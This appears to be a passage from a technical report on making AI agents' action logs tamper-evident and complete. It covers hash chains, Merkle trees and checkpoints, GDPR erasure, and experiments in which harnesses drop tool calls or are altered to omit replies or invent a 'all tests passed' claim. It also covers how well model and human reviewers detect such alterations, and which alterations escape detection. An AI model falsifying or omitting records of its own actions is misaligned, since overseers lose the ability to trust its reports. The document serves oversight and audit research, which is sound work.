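The case for a fixed standard rests largely on the faults described above. As long as each supplier chooses its own names and definitions, an investigator has to learn each system from scratch, and a regulator cannot compare two operators without risking the mistake of the two shops. The burden falls on outsiders, who have the least access to the people who know what the fields mean. A common format also helps operators, because they don't have to rebuild their instrumentation whenever they change supplier.

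OpenTelemetry's history supports the objection that a standard would freeze a practice that is still changing. If a regulator had made the mid-2024 conventions compulsory, companies would have had a legal format for chatbot calls just as they began to deploy agents. That format would have barely covered tool calls, which matter most in the kettle trace. Groves found that, as of early 2025, large outside suppliers had not fully adopted the early versions, and took the faster move towards version 1.37 and its successors as a sign that these later versions suit the work far better. Companies might have complied fully with a compulsory early version while keeping their useful records elsewhere.

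This is a good argument against fixing the whole vocabulary, but a much weaker one against fixing a small core, because the facts an investigator needs about an action do not depend on how models work. Auditors of human clerks also ask who acted, for whom, on what, with whose permission, when and with what result. OpenTelemetry already marks the general fields for error types and server addresses "Stable" in the same table where it marks every `gen_ai` attribute "Development". Standards bodies could likewise settle the fields for actions and permissions first, while those for reasoning, memory and planning continue to change under version numbers.

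The EU's approach does not fix a record format, since Article 12 names purposes and the draft international standard allows any schema. As a result, companies can comply with both and still produce records that nobody can compare. Having each operator publish versioned definitions of "success", "error" and "approval" would be a modest addition that removes much of this difficulty without dictating a format. Shop A could still report 98%, but a regulator would know that the figure counted orders accepted, not customers paid.

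## Showing that a log has not been changed

Clear definitions would let a regulator read shop A's records correctly, but the shop could still edit them before handing them over. Suppose no employee approved the £400 refund. Outside records show the amount, but only the shop's own log shows whether anyone approved it, and the shop has a motive to change that entry. Tamper-evident logging makes such a change detectable but cannot prevent it, because whoever controls a file can alter or delete it.

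### A chain of hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Finding two inputs with the same hash should be infeasible. Somebody who holds only the hash of a record can therefore check later whether a document is that exact record.

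The hashes match only if the records are identical to the byte. Two programs may write the same record with its fields in different orders, so the hashes differ even though nobody has changed the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids these false alarms by storing every entry in a binary format that allows only one field order and one way of writing each number.

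A hash chain ties the entries of a log together. The hash of each entry covers the entry's text and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The table shows a log with three entries. The shop later changes the second entry from "approved by: nobody" to "approved by: staff". The hashes are illustrative and much shorter than real ones.

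| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for a refund on order 5512 | `4f1a` | `4f1a` |
| 2 | Assistant refunds £400; approved by: nobody | `9c03` | `e25d` |
| 3 | Assistant emails the customer | `77be` | `1b60` |

If the shop changes the text and leaves the stored hashes alone, a reviewer who recomputes the chain gets `e25d` for entry 2 but finds `9c03` in the file. If the shop also replaces the stored hash for entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored hash was computed from the old value. Computing a hash requires no secret, so the shop can recompute the third hash as well and hand over a chain with no mismatches. An ordinary computer could do this for a million entries in seconds.

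### Checkpoints, signatures and timestamps

The shop's rewrite fails if someone else already has the value `77be`. A checkpoint is a short cryptographic summary of a log at one moment, kept by another party. For a hash chain, the latest hash is enough. If the shop sends that hash to the payment company every midnight, a reviewer can compare it with the last hash of the edited chain, `1b60`. The payment company doesn't need to store the log, and it learns nothing useful about the customer from the hash.

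A checkpoint protects only the entries recorded before it. If the refund went out at nine in the morning, the shop had 15 hours to rewrite the entry before the midnight checkpoint. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls and records its decisions in a hash chain. Kodathala acknowledges that somebody with privileged access could rewrite the whole database undetected unless an outside party held the latest hash.

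To sign a record digitally, the signer uses a private key to produce a value that anybody with the matching public key can check. If the shop signs its checkpoints, it cannot easily deny later that they came from it. However, the shop can still rewrite its log and sign the new version with the same key. The reviewer must also get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could sign a false log with a new key and supply the matching public key with it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a verifier for records of AI policy decisions that accepts only a key the auditor obtained independently.

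A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority that signs a hash of the record together with the time. It shows that the record existed by that time, but not when the event happened. The times inside the entries come from the shop's own clock.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to record a checkpoint. With a signed summary, a shared log or a timestamping authority, the parties must agree in advance whose key or service to trust. A public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, needs no such agreement but costs more. The researchers accept that a timestamping authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for a company with a regular auditor. A blockchain is easier to justify when two companies have a dispute and haven't already chosen a neutral party.

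Some machines cannot send checkpoints often. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) gives a method for protecting the entries that such a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. The steps appear in their earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The machine and a trusted computer share a starting key. After each entry, the machine hashes its current key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot work out the earlier keys from it, so cannot forge earlier entries. The attacker can delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time it is in contact with the machine.

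Schneier and Kelsey said that nothing protects entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine records. The method also protects better against a break-in than against a dishonest owner, because it depends on the machine deleting its old keys. An owner who planned from the start to falsify the log could keep a copy of the first key.

### Merkle trees

To show that an entry belongs to a long hash chain, the log's owner may have to supply everything between that entry and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a chain of 80 million events might need an 800 MB proof for one randomly chosen event, whereas their tree-shaped log needed 3 KB.

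The tree is a version of the Merkle tree, which hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The root serves as the checkpoint. In this log of eight entries, `a` to `h` are the hashes of the entries, and `ab` is the hash of `a` and `b` together:

```
                     root
                /             \
          abcd                  [efgh]
        /     \                 /     \
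   [ab]         cd          ef          gh
    / \         / \         / \         / \
  a     b     c    [d]    e     f     g     h
  |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
  1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
```

The three hashes in square brackets are the inclusion proof for entry 3. A reviewer who has entry 3, the proof and the root can check the entry in four steps:

1. Hash entry 3 to get `c`.
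2. Hash `c` with `d` to get `cd`.
3. Hash `ab` with `cd` to get `abcd`.
4. Hash `abcd` with `efgh` and compare the result with the root.

If the results match, entry 3 is in the log that the root summarises. The reviewer never sees the other seven entries, which may concern other customers. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

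An inclusion proof covers only one root, so the shop could still produce a new root tomorrow for a log whose earlier entries differ. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that a later log begins with every entry of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the payment company received the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The proof consists of `abcd`, `ef` and `gh`. The company first hashes `abcd` with `ef`, which must give the old root. It then hashes `ef` with `gh` and hashes `abcd` with the result, which must give the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the maximum size of a consistency proof for a log of n entries as log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one. For a billion entries, the maximum is 31 hashes.

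### How Certificate Transparency works

The methods in RFC 9162 come from Certificate Transparency, which has used Merkle trees on a very large scale since the 2010s. A web browser trusts a bank's site because a certificate authority has issued a certificate for it. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked might issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. Certificate Transparency has authorities submit their certificates to public logs, so the bank can watch for any it did not request.

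When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen that timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence that the log has misbehaved. This makes a bad certificate hard to hide, though it does not stop an authority from issuing one.

A dishonest log operator could still show one history to the bank and another to browsers, with valid proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues did not specify defences against this and told users to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach had proposed that auditors detect it by exchanging the checkpoints they receive and demanding consistency proofs between them. Their design relies on at least one incorruptible auditor and detects nothing if nobody audits the log.

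Public logs on this scale are expensive. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put the annual cloud bill for the older logs at the certificate authority Let's Encrypt at nearly seven figures. Monitors trying to read everything had also repeatedly overloaded logs. The newer type of log publishes its tree as fixed files, which are cheaper to copy and serve. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only this type as in operation.

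### Loggers for AI agents

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents. Zhang argues that people should have a verifiable record of what agents do on computers those people own, and presents a system called PunkGo to provide it. A single trusted program checks whether each action is within the agent's permissions and budget, and can hold the action until a person approves it. The program then adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

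Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. At 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was still only 448 bytes, but producing it took 19 milliseconds because the program first loaded every hash in the tree. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical, so this version could not support a large service.

The flight recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and sends a summary of each batch to a public blockchain. It records what the agent intended to do, which policy applied, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. Recording took a median of about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Sealing each batch took around 30 milliseconds. The estimated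 blockchain fees for 100,000 events were $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding entries to a list in memory, but still handled about 44,600 events a second. A single step of an AI workflow typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so for most operators the time needed to compute hashes is not a good reason to do without them.

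The detection tests are less impressive than the speed results. Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, and its hash no longer matched the one in the tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final entry, because no later entry could reveal the change. Adding the Merkle tree raised detection to 100%. An attacker who also recomputed the later hashes would have passed a check of the chain alone at every position, so the 90% figure applies only to attackers who don't recompute them. A more demanding test presented a second, internally valid version of the log, which only the blockchain checkpoints detected.

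The protection both designs offer also depends on who controls the machine. PunkGo has no defence against somebody with full administrative access, who could stop the program, alter the storage and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer that person is usually the owner, so PunkGo can give owners good evidence about their agents, but without an outside checkpoint it gives other people little protection against the owner. The flight recorder can protect entries made before an attacker took over if the blockchain, or a copy of the log elsewhere, survives, but it cannot guarantee that later entries are genuine.

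PunkGo also does not record actions it refuses. Zhang left them out deliberately and suggests recording them as an optional extension. Without that extension, an investigator could not tell from the log if an agent had tried 50 times to read a forbidden file.

### The gap between an action and its record

Hashes protect an entry only once it exists. In the kettle case, the harness might send the refund order and then crash before it writes the entry. The customer would have the money, but the shop's log would contain a valid chain that ends just before the refund.

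An entry can be lost even after the program has written it. Operating systems often keep new data in memory before moving it to disk, and a power failure in that interval destroys it. Beshane shows that no system can both confirm a record before it is safely stored and guarantee that it survives an immediate crash. The study's system records this choice in a signed receipt. In its fast mode, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. Its two safer modes issue no receipt until the operating system reports that the data has reached storage.

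The safer modes are much slower. With four threads (parallel workers) on an Apple M4 Pro, the fast mode took a median of 0.14 milliseconds and handled about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for storage raised the median to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 a second. More threads did not help, because the program writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. A shop that issues a few refunds a minute would hardly notice the delay, but a service that makes thousands of decisions a second could not use this design as it stands. The measurements come from one computer and one simple policy rule, so the ratio between the modes could be quite different on other hardware. They also, in effect, correct an earlier paper on the same system, whose prototype had failed to reproduce the paper's performance claims.

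If a write to the log fails, Beshane's program stops instead of continuing with a gap in the record, while AgentTrace lets the agent carry on. Stopping seems justified for payments, where an unrecorded action can do real harm, but excessive for an assistant that answers questions about opening hours.

Even if entries are stored safely, a crash can make the log wrong. It can leave a refund without an entry if the shop stores the entry afterwards, or an entry for a refund that never happened if the shop stores it first. The shop can deal with this by writing one entry before the refund and another after it. If the second entry is missing, a reviewer knows to check with the payment company.

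Certificate Transparency had a similar gap. Under the older design, a log could immediately return a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, by convention 24 hours. Aas reports that important logs missed this deadline several times, and a log that misses it risks losing browsers' trust. The newer logs add the certificate before they return the timestamp, which makes the reply slightly slower.

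### Erasing personal data from a log that only grows

The customer with the broken kettle may later ask the shop to delete their complaint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions, but removing or rewriting an old entry would break the chain. Zhang suggests that legal duties to keep logs, such as those in the AI Act, may override some requests. Those duties might not do so for a shop assistant, or after the required period has ended.

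The usual answer is to keep the text of the complaint in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. The shop can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. Much of the official guidance concerns blockchains, where deletion is hardest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. According to 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025), the draft recommended keeping personal data off the blockchain where possible and storing only hashes or similar references on it. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final text differs very little from the draft, and that the board does not accept the technology's difficulties as an excuse for breaking the law.

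A hash may still be personal data. *Blockchain Security by Design Framework for Trust and Adoption in IoT Environment* (2021) gives the Dutch regulator's reasons. The original data often still exists, along with a table that links it to the hash, and somebody might recover the original by trying many possible inputs. This is easy when there are few possible inputs, as with phone numbers, because a computer can hash every valid number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided that the log's operator keeps the value secret and deletes it with the text.

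Another approach is to encrypt the content and destroy the key when someone asks for erasure. Kodathala's gateway keeps message content and tool arguments encrypted and clears them on request, leaving the row in place so the chain can still be verified. In the flight recorder, each event has its own key, but deleting that key alone does not erase the content, because the operator can derive it again from a key for the whole batch.

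Deleting the encryption key may also not be enough to satisfy the law. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) argues that encrypted personal data remains subject to data protection duties. *A position paper on GDPR compliance in sharded blockchains* (2020) cites the French regulator's view that making encrypted data inaccessible is not the same as erasing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore do not claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

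Separate storage also carries the risk, noted earlier, that the shop could delete every complaint and still have an intact list of hashes, as *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain* (2023) warns. Crosby and Wallach's log partly addresses this because it can prove that the owner deleted only events that fitted an agreed rule, such as those past a certain age. For individual requests, the shop could log each erasure with its date and legal reason, so that a reviewer can at least ask why half the complaints from one week are missing.

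### What a valid chain and signature establish

Each check supports a narrow conclusion, assuming that the hash function and the signature method are sound.

| Successful check | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | The entries and hashes in the file agree with one another | The owner rewrote the entire file |
| Chain that matches another party's checkpoint | The entries up to that point are unchanged since the other party received the checkpoint | The owner edited them earlier, or changed later ones |
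| Inclusion proof | A particular entry is in the log with that root | Other people received a different root |
| Consistency proof | The later log begins with the whole of the earlier one | Other people received a different history |
| Signature | Somebody with the private key signed exactly this data | The signer lied, or a thief used the key |
| Trusted timestamp | The data existed by the stated time | The event happened much earlier, or never |

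A signature helps to establish who is responsible for a message, but not whether the message is true. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes signed records for groups of agents and robots, and has to assume that nobody steals a key. Even then, a malicious insider's message passes every check, because the insider did sign it.

A valid log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that leaving out an action does not affect the signatures or checkpoints of the remaining entries. For the £400 refund, a valid chain that matches the midnight checkpoint shows what the shop's log contained at midnight. If the entry reads "approved by: nobody", the shop cannot plausibly claim that somebody altered it afterwards. If it reads "approved by: staff", the reviewer knows that the shop's system had recorded an approval by midnight, but must still find the member of staff and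 ask whether they approved the refund.

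## Showing that a log leaves nothing out

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for fixing software faults, accepts one tool call per reply from its model. If a reply contains several, the harness rejects it and prompts the model to send just one. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent unmodified, with GPT-5.5 as the model, and found tool calls missing from the record in 19 of 28 runs. The records lacked 37 of the 412 calls the model had sent. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the researchers could not explain the other 2. The records looked orderly and gave no sign that anything was missing. The researchers found the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

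Suppose the shop's harness worked the same way, and the assistant responded to the kettle complaint by requesting three £40 refunds at once. The harness would reject the requests, the assistant would then request one refund, and the shop's log would show only that single, sensible request. A manager deciding how far to trust the assistant with money would not learn that it had first asked for three refunds, which is the most useful fact about the run.

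A hash chain will still verify if the program never recorded some events, because it tests only integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since the program wrote them. Completeness means that the log contains everything it should. Neither property makes the entries true, since a log can hold one unaltered entry for every refund and still have the wrong amounts.

### Valid chains with missing entries

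An ordinary breakdown can cause a log to lose entries. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a service that checks each of an agent's tool calls against an organisation's rules. The service adds its decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot record the decision. Over 70 runs, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system, or filled its storage, while a client sent 155,946 requests. Shaw then compared the chain with the client's own list of the answers it received, and found exactly one record for every decision on the list.

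Shaw then weakened the service by letting the database confirm a write before the data reached the disk. Across five runs, crashes destroyed the records of seven decisions that the client had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed verification, because losing the newest entries shortens a chain but leaves the remaining links intact. An outside checkpoint would rarely be recent enough to cover such entries, but the client's list revealed the loss immediately.

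The faults also kept 287 recorded decisions from reaching the client in the 70 runs, and delayed another 4,548 until after it had stopped waiting. A recorded "allow" therefore does not show that the agent acted. If the client gets no answer, a setting determines what it does, and the product's default is to let the action run and note it in a separate file. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and did not test power cuts.

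A hash chain gives even less protection against the program that writes it. Dai and colleagues added one to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and then altered aider. In 14 runs, the altered program left the model's first reply out of the record. In 14 others, it added a claim that every test had passed, which the model had never made. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider wrote.

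### One writer in sixteen frameworks

The researchers examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept a log that the software only added to, and the other thirteen kept no such log. One of the three logs had a checksum, but the software that wrote the log also computed the checksum. The researchers also graded the main record of each session on a finer scale, and found that fourteen of the sixteen frameworks kept no lasting record, or rewrote or deleted it in normal use.

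A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Two people rechecked some of the first model's verdicts on other properties, but none of these. The sample leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so the finding may not hold for closed systems.

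### What a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could notice from the record alone that something is wrong with it. They used fourteen short programming tasks, eight rebuilt from real production failures and six taken from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software faults. Five harnesses attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did 84 more runs with GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses.

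Three models then read the records of the first 140 runs, one record at a time. Each record came with the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to identify what the agent did and what the fault was, determine whether the agent had fixed it and whether anybody had altered the record, and quote the passages they relied on.

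A program located each quotation and labelled it according to who wrote it. The agent's own words counted as narration. Anything else counted as corroborated, even tool output that the harness had filed, so the standard was lenient. For example, one record contained tool output showing that a test file was unchanged, which counted as corroborated, followed by the agent's message that all checks had passed, which counted as narration. The readers also labelled their own quotations, so their labels could be compared with the program's. Human annotators labelled 100 of the quotations and agreed with the program on 82.

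For the question about alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one about an event that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, identified the altered one only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

| Reader | Names the fault | Quotations it calls corroborated | Quotations the program finds corroborated | Altered records it notices | Unaltered records it calls altered |
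|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panels | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The record clearly helped readers find the fault, since models given only the final code named it in at most 17% of runs. Some of that success came from the two outside items, because Sonnet named the fault in 64% of runs when it had those items and no record. The scores may also be too high, because models graded the answers and people who regraded a sample were stricter. Of the 25 answers in the sample that were based on the record, people accepted 12, while the model graders had accepted 18.

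The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. All three models overstated how much of it was corroborated, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. Only 16% to 22% of their quotations came from material written outside the harness. That material establishes what the fault was and how the code ended up, but the only evidence of what happened in between is the harness's own record.

Gemini flagged most of the altered records, but also two in five of the unaltered ones, so its warnings would be of little use to an auditor. Sonnet's warnings were the most reliable, but it missed half the alterations. Sonnet and DeepSeek both detected omissions less often than fabrications. Sonnet detected 39% of the omissions and 66% of the fabrications, and DeepSeek detected 22% and 80%.

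Tests on the records that aider had falsified as it ran suggest why omissions are harder to detect. When the researchers asked Sonnet only what had happened, it quoted the invented claim as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When they asked outright whether the records were faithful, it picked out the claim in all 14. The direct question did not help with missing replies. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with missing replies unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, and DeepSeek flagged the honest records more often than the incomplete ones. A better model might catch more invented entries because they can conflict with the rest of the record, whereas an omission may leave no such conflict.

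### A second record of the same run

A second writer is a party or component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Whatever else a harness does, it has to call the model and it has to act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at those two points:

1. At the model boundary, all traffic between the harness and the model passes through a logging server, which stores every request and every reply.
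2. At the environment boundary, a recorder lists every process that starts and every file that changes. It also stores each process's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which normally shows whether it succeeded.
3. Both recorders write to a ledger outside the harness. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
4. A small program copies the harness's record as it grows, so any later edit to the file is visible.
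5. After the run, another program splits the harness's record into units, each of which is one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output. It looks for every unit of the ledger's model traffic in the record, and then for every unit of the record in the ledger.

The first search finds omissions, and the second finds fabrications and rewrites. In the kettle case, the comparison might look like this:

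| Ledger | Shop's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks for a refund of £40 | The model asks for a refund of £40 | Match |
| The model asks for a second refund of £40 | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | The model reports that a manager agreed | Fabrication |
| The harness tells the model "payment declined" | The harness told the model "payment accepted" | Rewrite |

A program makes the comparison because giving a reader the ledger helped little. When the three models received the ledger together with the record of the first 140 runs, the share of runs in which they named the fault changed by about two percentage points or less. The researchers did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations.

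Accountants have long checked records in both directions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, separates the claim that recorded transactions occurred from the claim that the accounts include every transaction. An auditor can test the first by picking entries in the ledger and looking for documents that support them. To test the second, the auditor has to start from the documents and look for matching entries, because a sample drawn from the ledger can't contain an entry that is missing from it. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, says a common fault in the audits it reviews is that auditors draw their sales samples from ledger reports when they should consider starting from sales orders or till rolls. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the method to agents, and asks for reconciliation in both directions before anybody accepts a claim that every external action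 is in the log.

The two accounts must also come from different sources. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a check that compares the changes an agent made to a set of files or other objects with the log's list of approved and executed actions. The run fails if either contains something the other lacks. This would expose a log entry for an action that never took place, or a change to the wrong file. However, by the paper's definitions, the runtime reports both the changes and the actions, so a runtime that falsified both consistently would pass.

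### How much the comparison found

The two searches found every omission and every invented claim in the 28 runs that aider falsified as it worked. The other tests used altered copies of finished records.

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged by the search for fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
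| DeepSeek runs, one unfamiliar record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row is of little use for judging how the program would perform in an audit, since an auditor does not have the original. The DeepSeek test is more realistic because the program read only the record itself, and the researchers had written the rules for splitting records into units without seeing the records in this test. The program reported 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications.

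That test has two false-alarm figures because Dai and colleagues counted with two sets of exemptions. A harness legitimately records some text that never passes between it and the model, so they exempt certain kinds of entry. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the search wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, or about a third. After they read the records and added exemptions, it flagged one. Most of the 37 were flagged because of the output of the run's last tool call, which the harness records but has no reason to send back to the model. The researchers had already exempted this output for one harness and extended the exemption to two others. The correction was reasonable, but they chose the new exemptions using the same records on which they measured the error rate, and they say the lower figure is not a clean measurement.

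They therefore fixed every rule and exemption before the GPT-5.5 runs began. The search for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, but for calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. The program also flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger of the wrong run, so the rules were not too lenient to flag anything.

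The figure of 52 in the last row of the table relies on a correction to the preregistered scoring. The scoring script could not properly read the format of one harness and counted only 3 of that harness's 8 omissions. The researchers later decoded the format and found all 8.

The zeros apply to five record formats that the researchers had studied closely. An auditor who meets a new format should probably expect something closer to the 37 at first, and someone will have to investigate each alarm. A separate test against a deliberate adversary exposed one gap in the checks, which a small change to the rules closed.

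The comparison also gives a rough idea of how often records go wrong without interference. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 had gaps or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. With the same harness, 4 of 28 SWE-agent records were misleading under Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12 under DeepSeek and 15 under GPT-5.5. An operator that changed its model could therefore introduce gaps in its log without changing the harness. The automatic search, with its thresholds fixed in advance, found 15 of the 19 incomplete SWE-agent records under GPT-5.5.

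The ledger adds modest overhead. It has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much space, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept each version. The logging server delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

### Where the second writer is blind

The clearest gap is at the end of a run. The last tool output never goes back to the model, so the model-side ledger does not contain it. The environment side holds only the exit code of the process that produced it. In the GPT-5.5 test on three harnesses, the program missed only one rewrite, which changed a final test result from failed to passed. Checking the exit code could reveal that change, but not a false sentence in the middle of a long report. The search for fabrications also ignores prompts that the harness writes,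 since no outside party can confirm them.

A more serious problem arises if the harness gives the model the same false information that it puts in the record, because the falsehood then enters the ledger as a genuine message. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The false result appeared in 11 of 14 runs, and checking the exit codes caught all 11, with no false alarms on 14 honest runs. In two of the runs, the fault remained at the end. Sonnet correctly reported this from the record alone, but when it also had the ledger, the repeated false result made it more confident in that result, and it said that the agent had fixed the fault.

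It is unclear how far the results apply to other work, because all the tasks involved programming, none lasted more than seven minutes, and the researchers were the only operator. In the GPT-5.5 runs, they also blocked the harness from reaching anything on the network except the logging server. A shop's assistant could not work that way, because it has to reach a payment company and an email service. Each of those connections would need its own recorder, and somebody would have to choose an equivalent of an exit code for refunds, most obviously the payment company's ledger.

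Above all, the design assumes an honest operator. The second writer guards against a harness that misreports, but the operator usually runs both the harness and the ledger. A shop that wanted to hide the £400 refund could change both records to match. Unless a copy exists outside the operator's control, comparing the two shows only whether the operator's own records agree.

### The model provider's copy

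One way around this is to use the provider's stored requests and replies, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses. Every copy matched the ledger's byte for byte, and the two searches reached the same findings on all 84 runs when they used the provider's copies. If an operator had edited its ledger afterwards, the copies would not have matched.

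The copies were less complete for the two harnesses added later, which stream the model's replies as it writes them. The provider returned copies of 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other, so about a quarter had no outside copy. The test covered only one provider. Under the zero-retention terms described earlier, a provider may keep no copy, and a copy from a provider that also hosts the agent is not independent.

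PCAOB treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. If a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor has to find out how the company received and stored it, and test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent this. By the same reasoning, an export of provider records that the shop downloads and hands over is weaker evidence than one that the provider sends straight to the auditor.

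Even if the provider's copy is perfect, it records only what went into and came out of the model. To learn whether a refund went through, the auditor also needs the payment company's ledger.

### Records that bind both sides

The payment company is more than a convenient source here, because it took part in the event. Computer scientists worked out how to use such a counterpart long before there were AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, considered networks of machines with different owners who do not trust one another. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. If the shop and the payment company used the method, a refund order would go through these steps:

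1. The shop's machine logs the order. It sends the order with a signed hash that covers this entry and everything before it.
2. The payment company's machine checks the signature and logs the order as received, together with the shop's signed hash.
3. It returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log.

Each side now holds proof that the other logged the message. If the shop later deletes the order, its log no longer matches the hash it signed. The shop also cannot invent a reply from the payment company, because an entry for a received message must include the sender's signature. Unlike the ledger in the *Hearsay* experiments, this arrangement does not need an honest operator running the recorder.

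In the rest of the PeerReview design, other machines act as witnesses. They fetch a machine's log, feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of its software and check that the outputs match. This works only for software that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Agents built on language models generally do not, so exchanging signed receipts suits them much better than replay.

Newer designs for AI agents use similar methods. Du and Chen store delivery receipts alongside signed messages, so a message with a receipt but no entry goes on a list of missing evidence. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and numbers the entries on each channel. If the numbers skip from 16 to 18, the reviewer knows an entry is missing but not what it contained.

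All these methods depend on which channels they cover and who is at the other end. Haeberlen and colleagues' method cannot detect a message between two dishonest machines if both omit it and it affects nobody else. Their guarantee also requires each machine, or at least one of its witnesses, to be honest. Numbering reveals gaps only on a recorded channel, and Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor working from the record cannot see influence outside that channel. If the shop's assistant could also issue store credit through an old staff account that no recorder covered, the shop's log, the provider's copy and the payment company's ledger could all agree and still omit the credit.

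## Which traces count as evidence, and how much weight each carries

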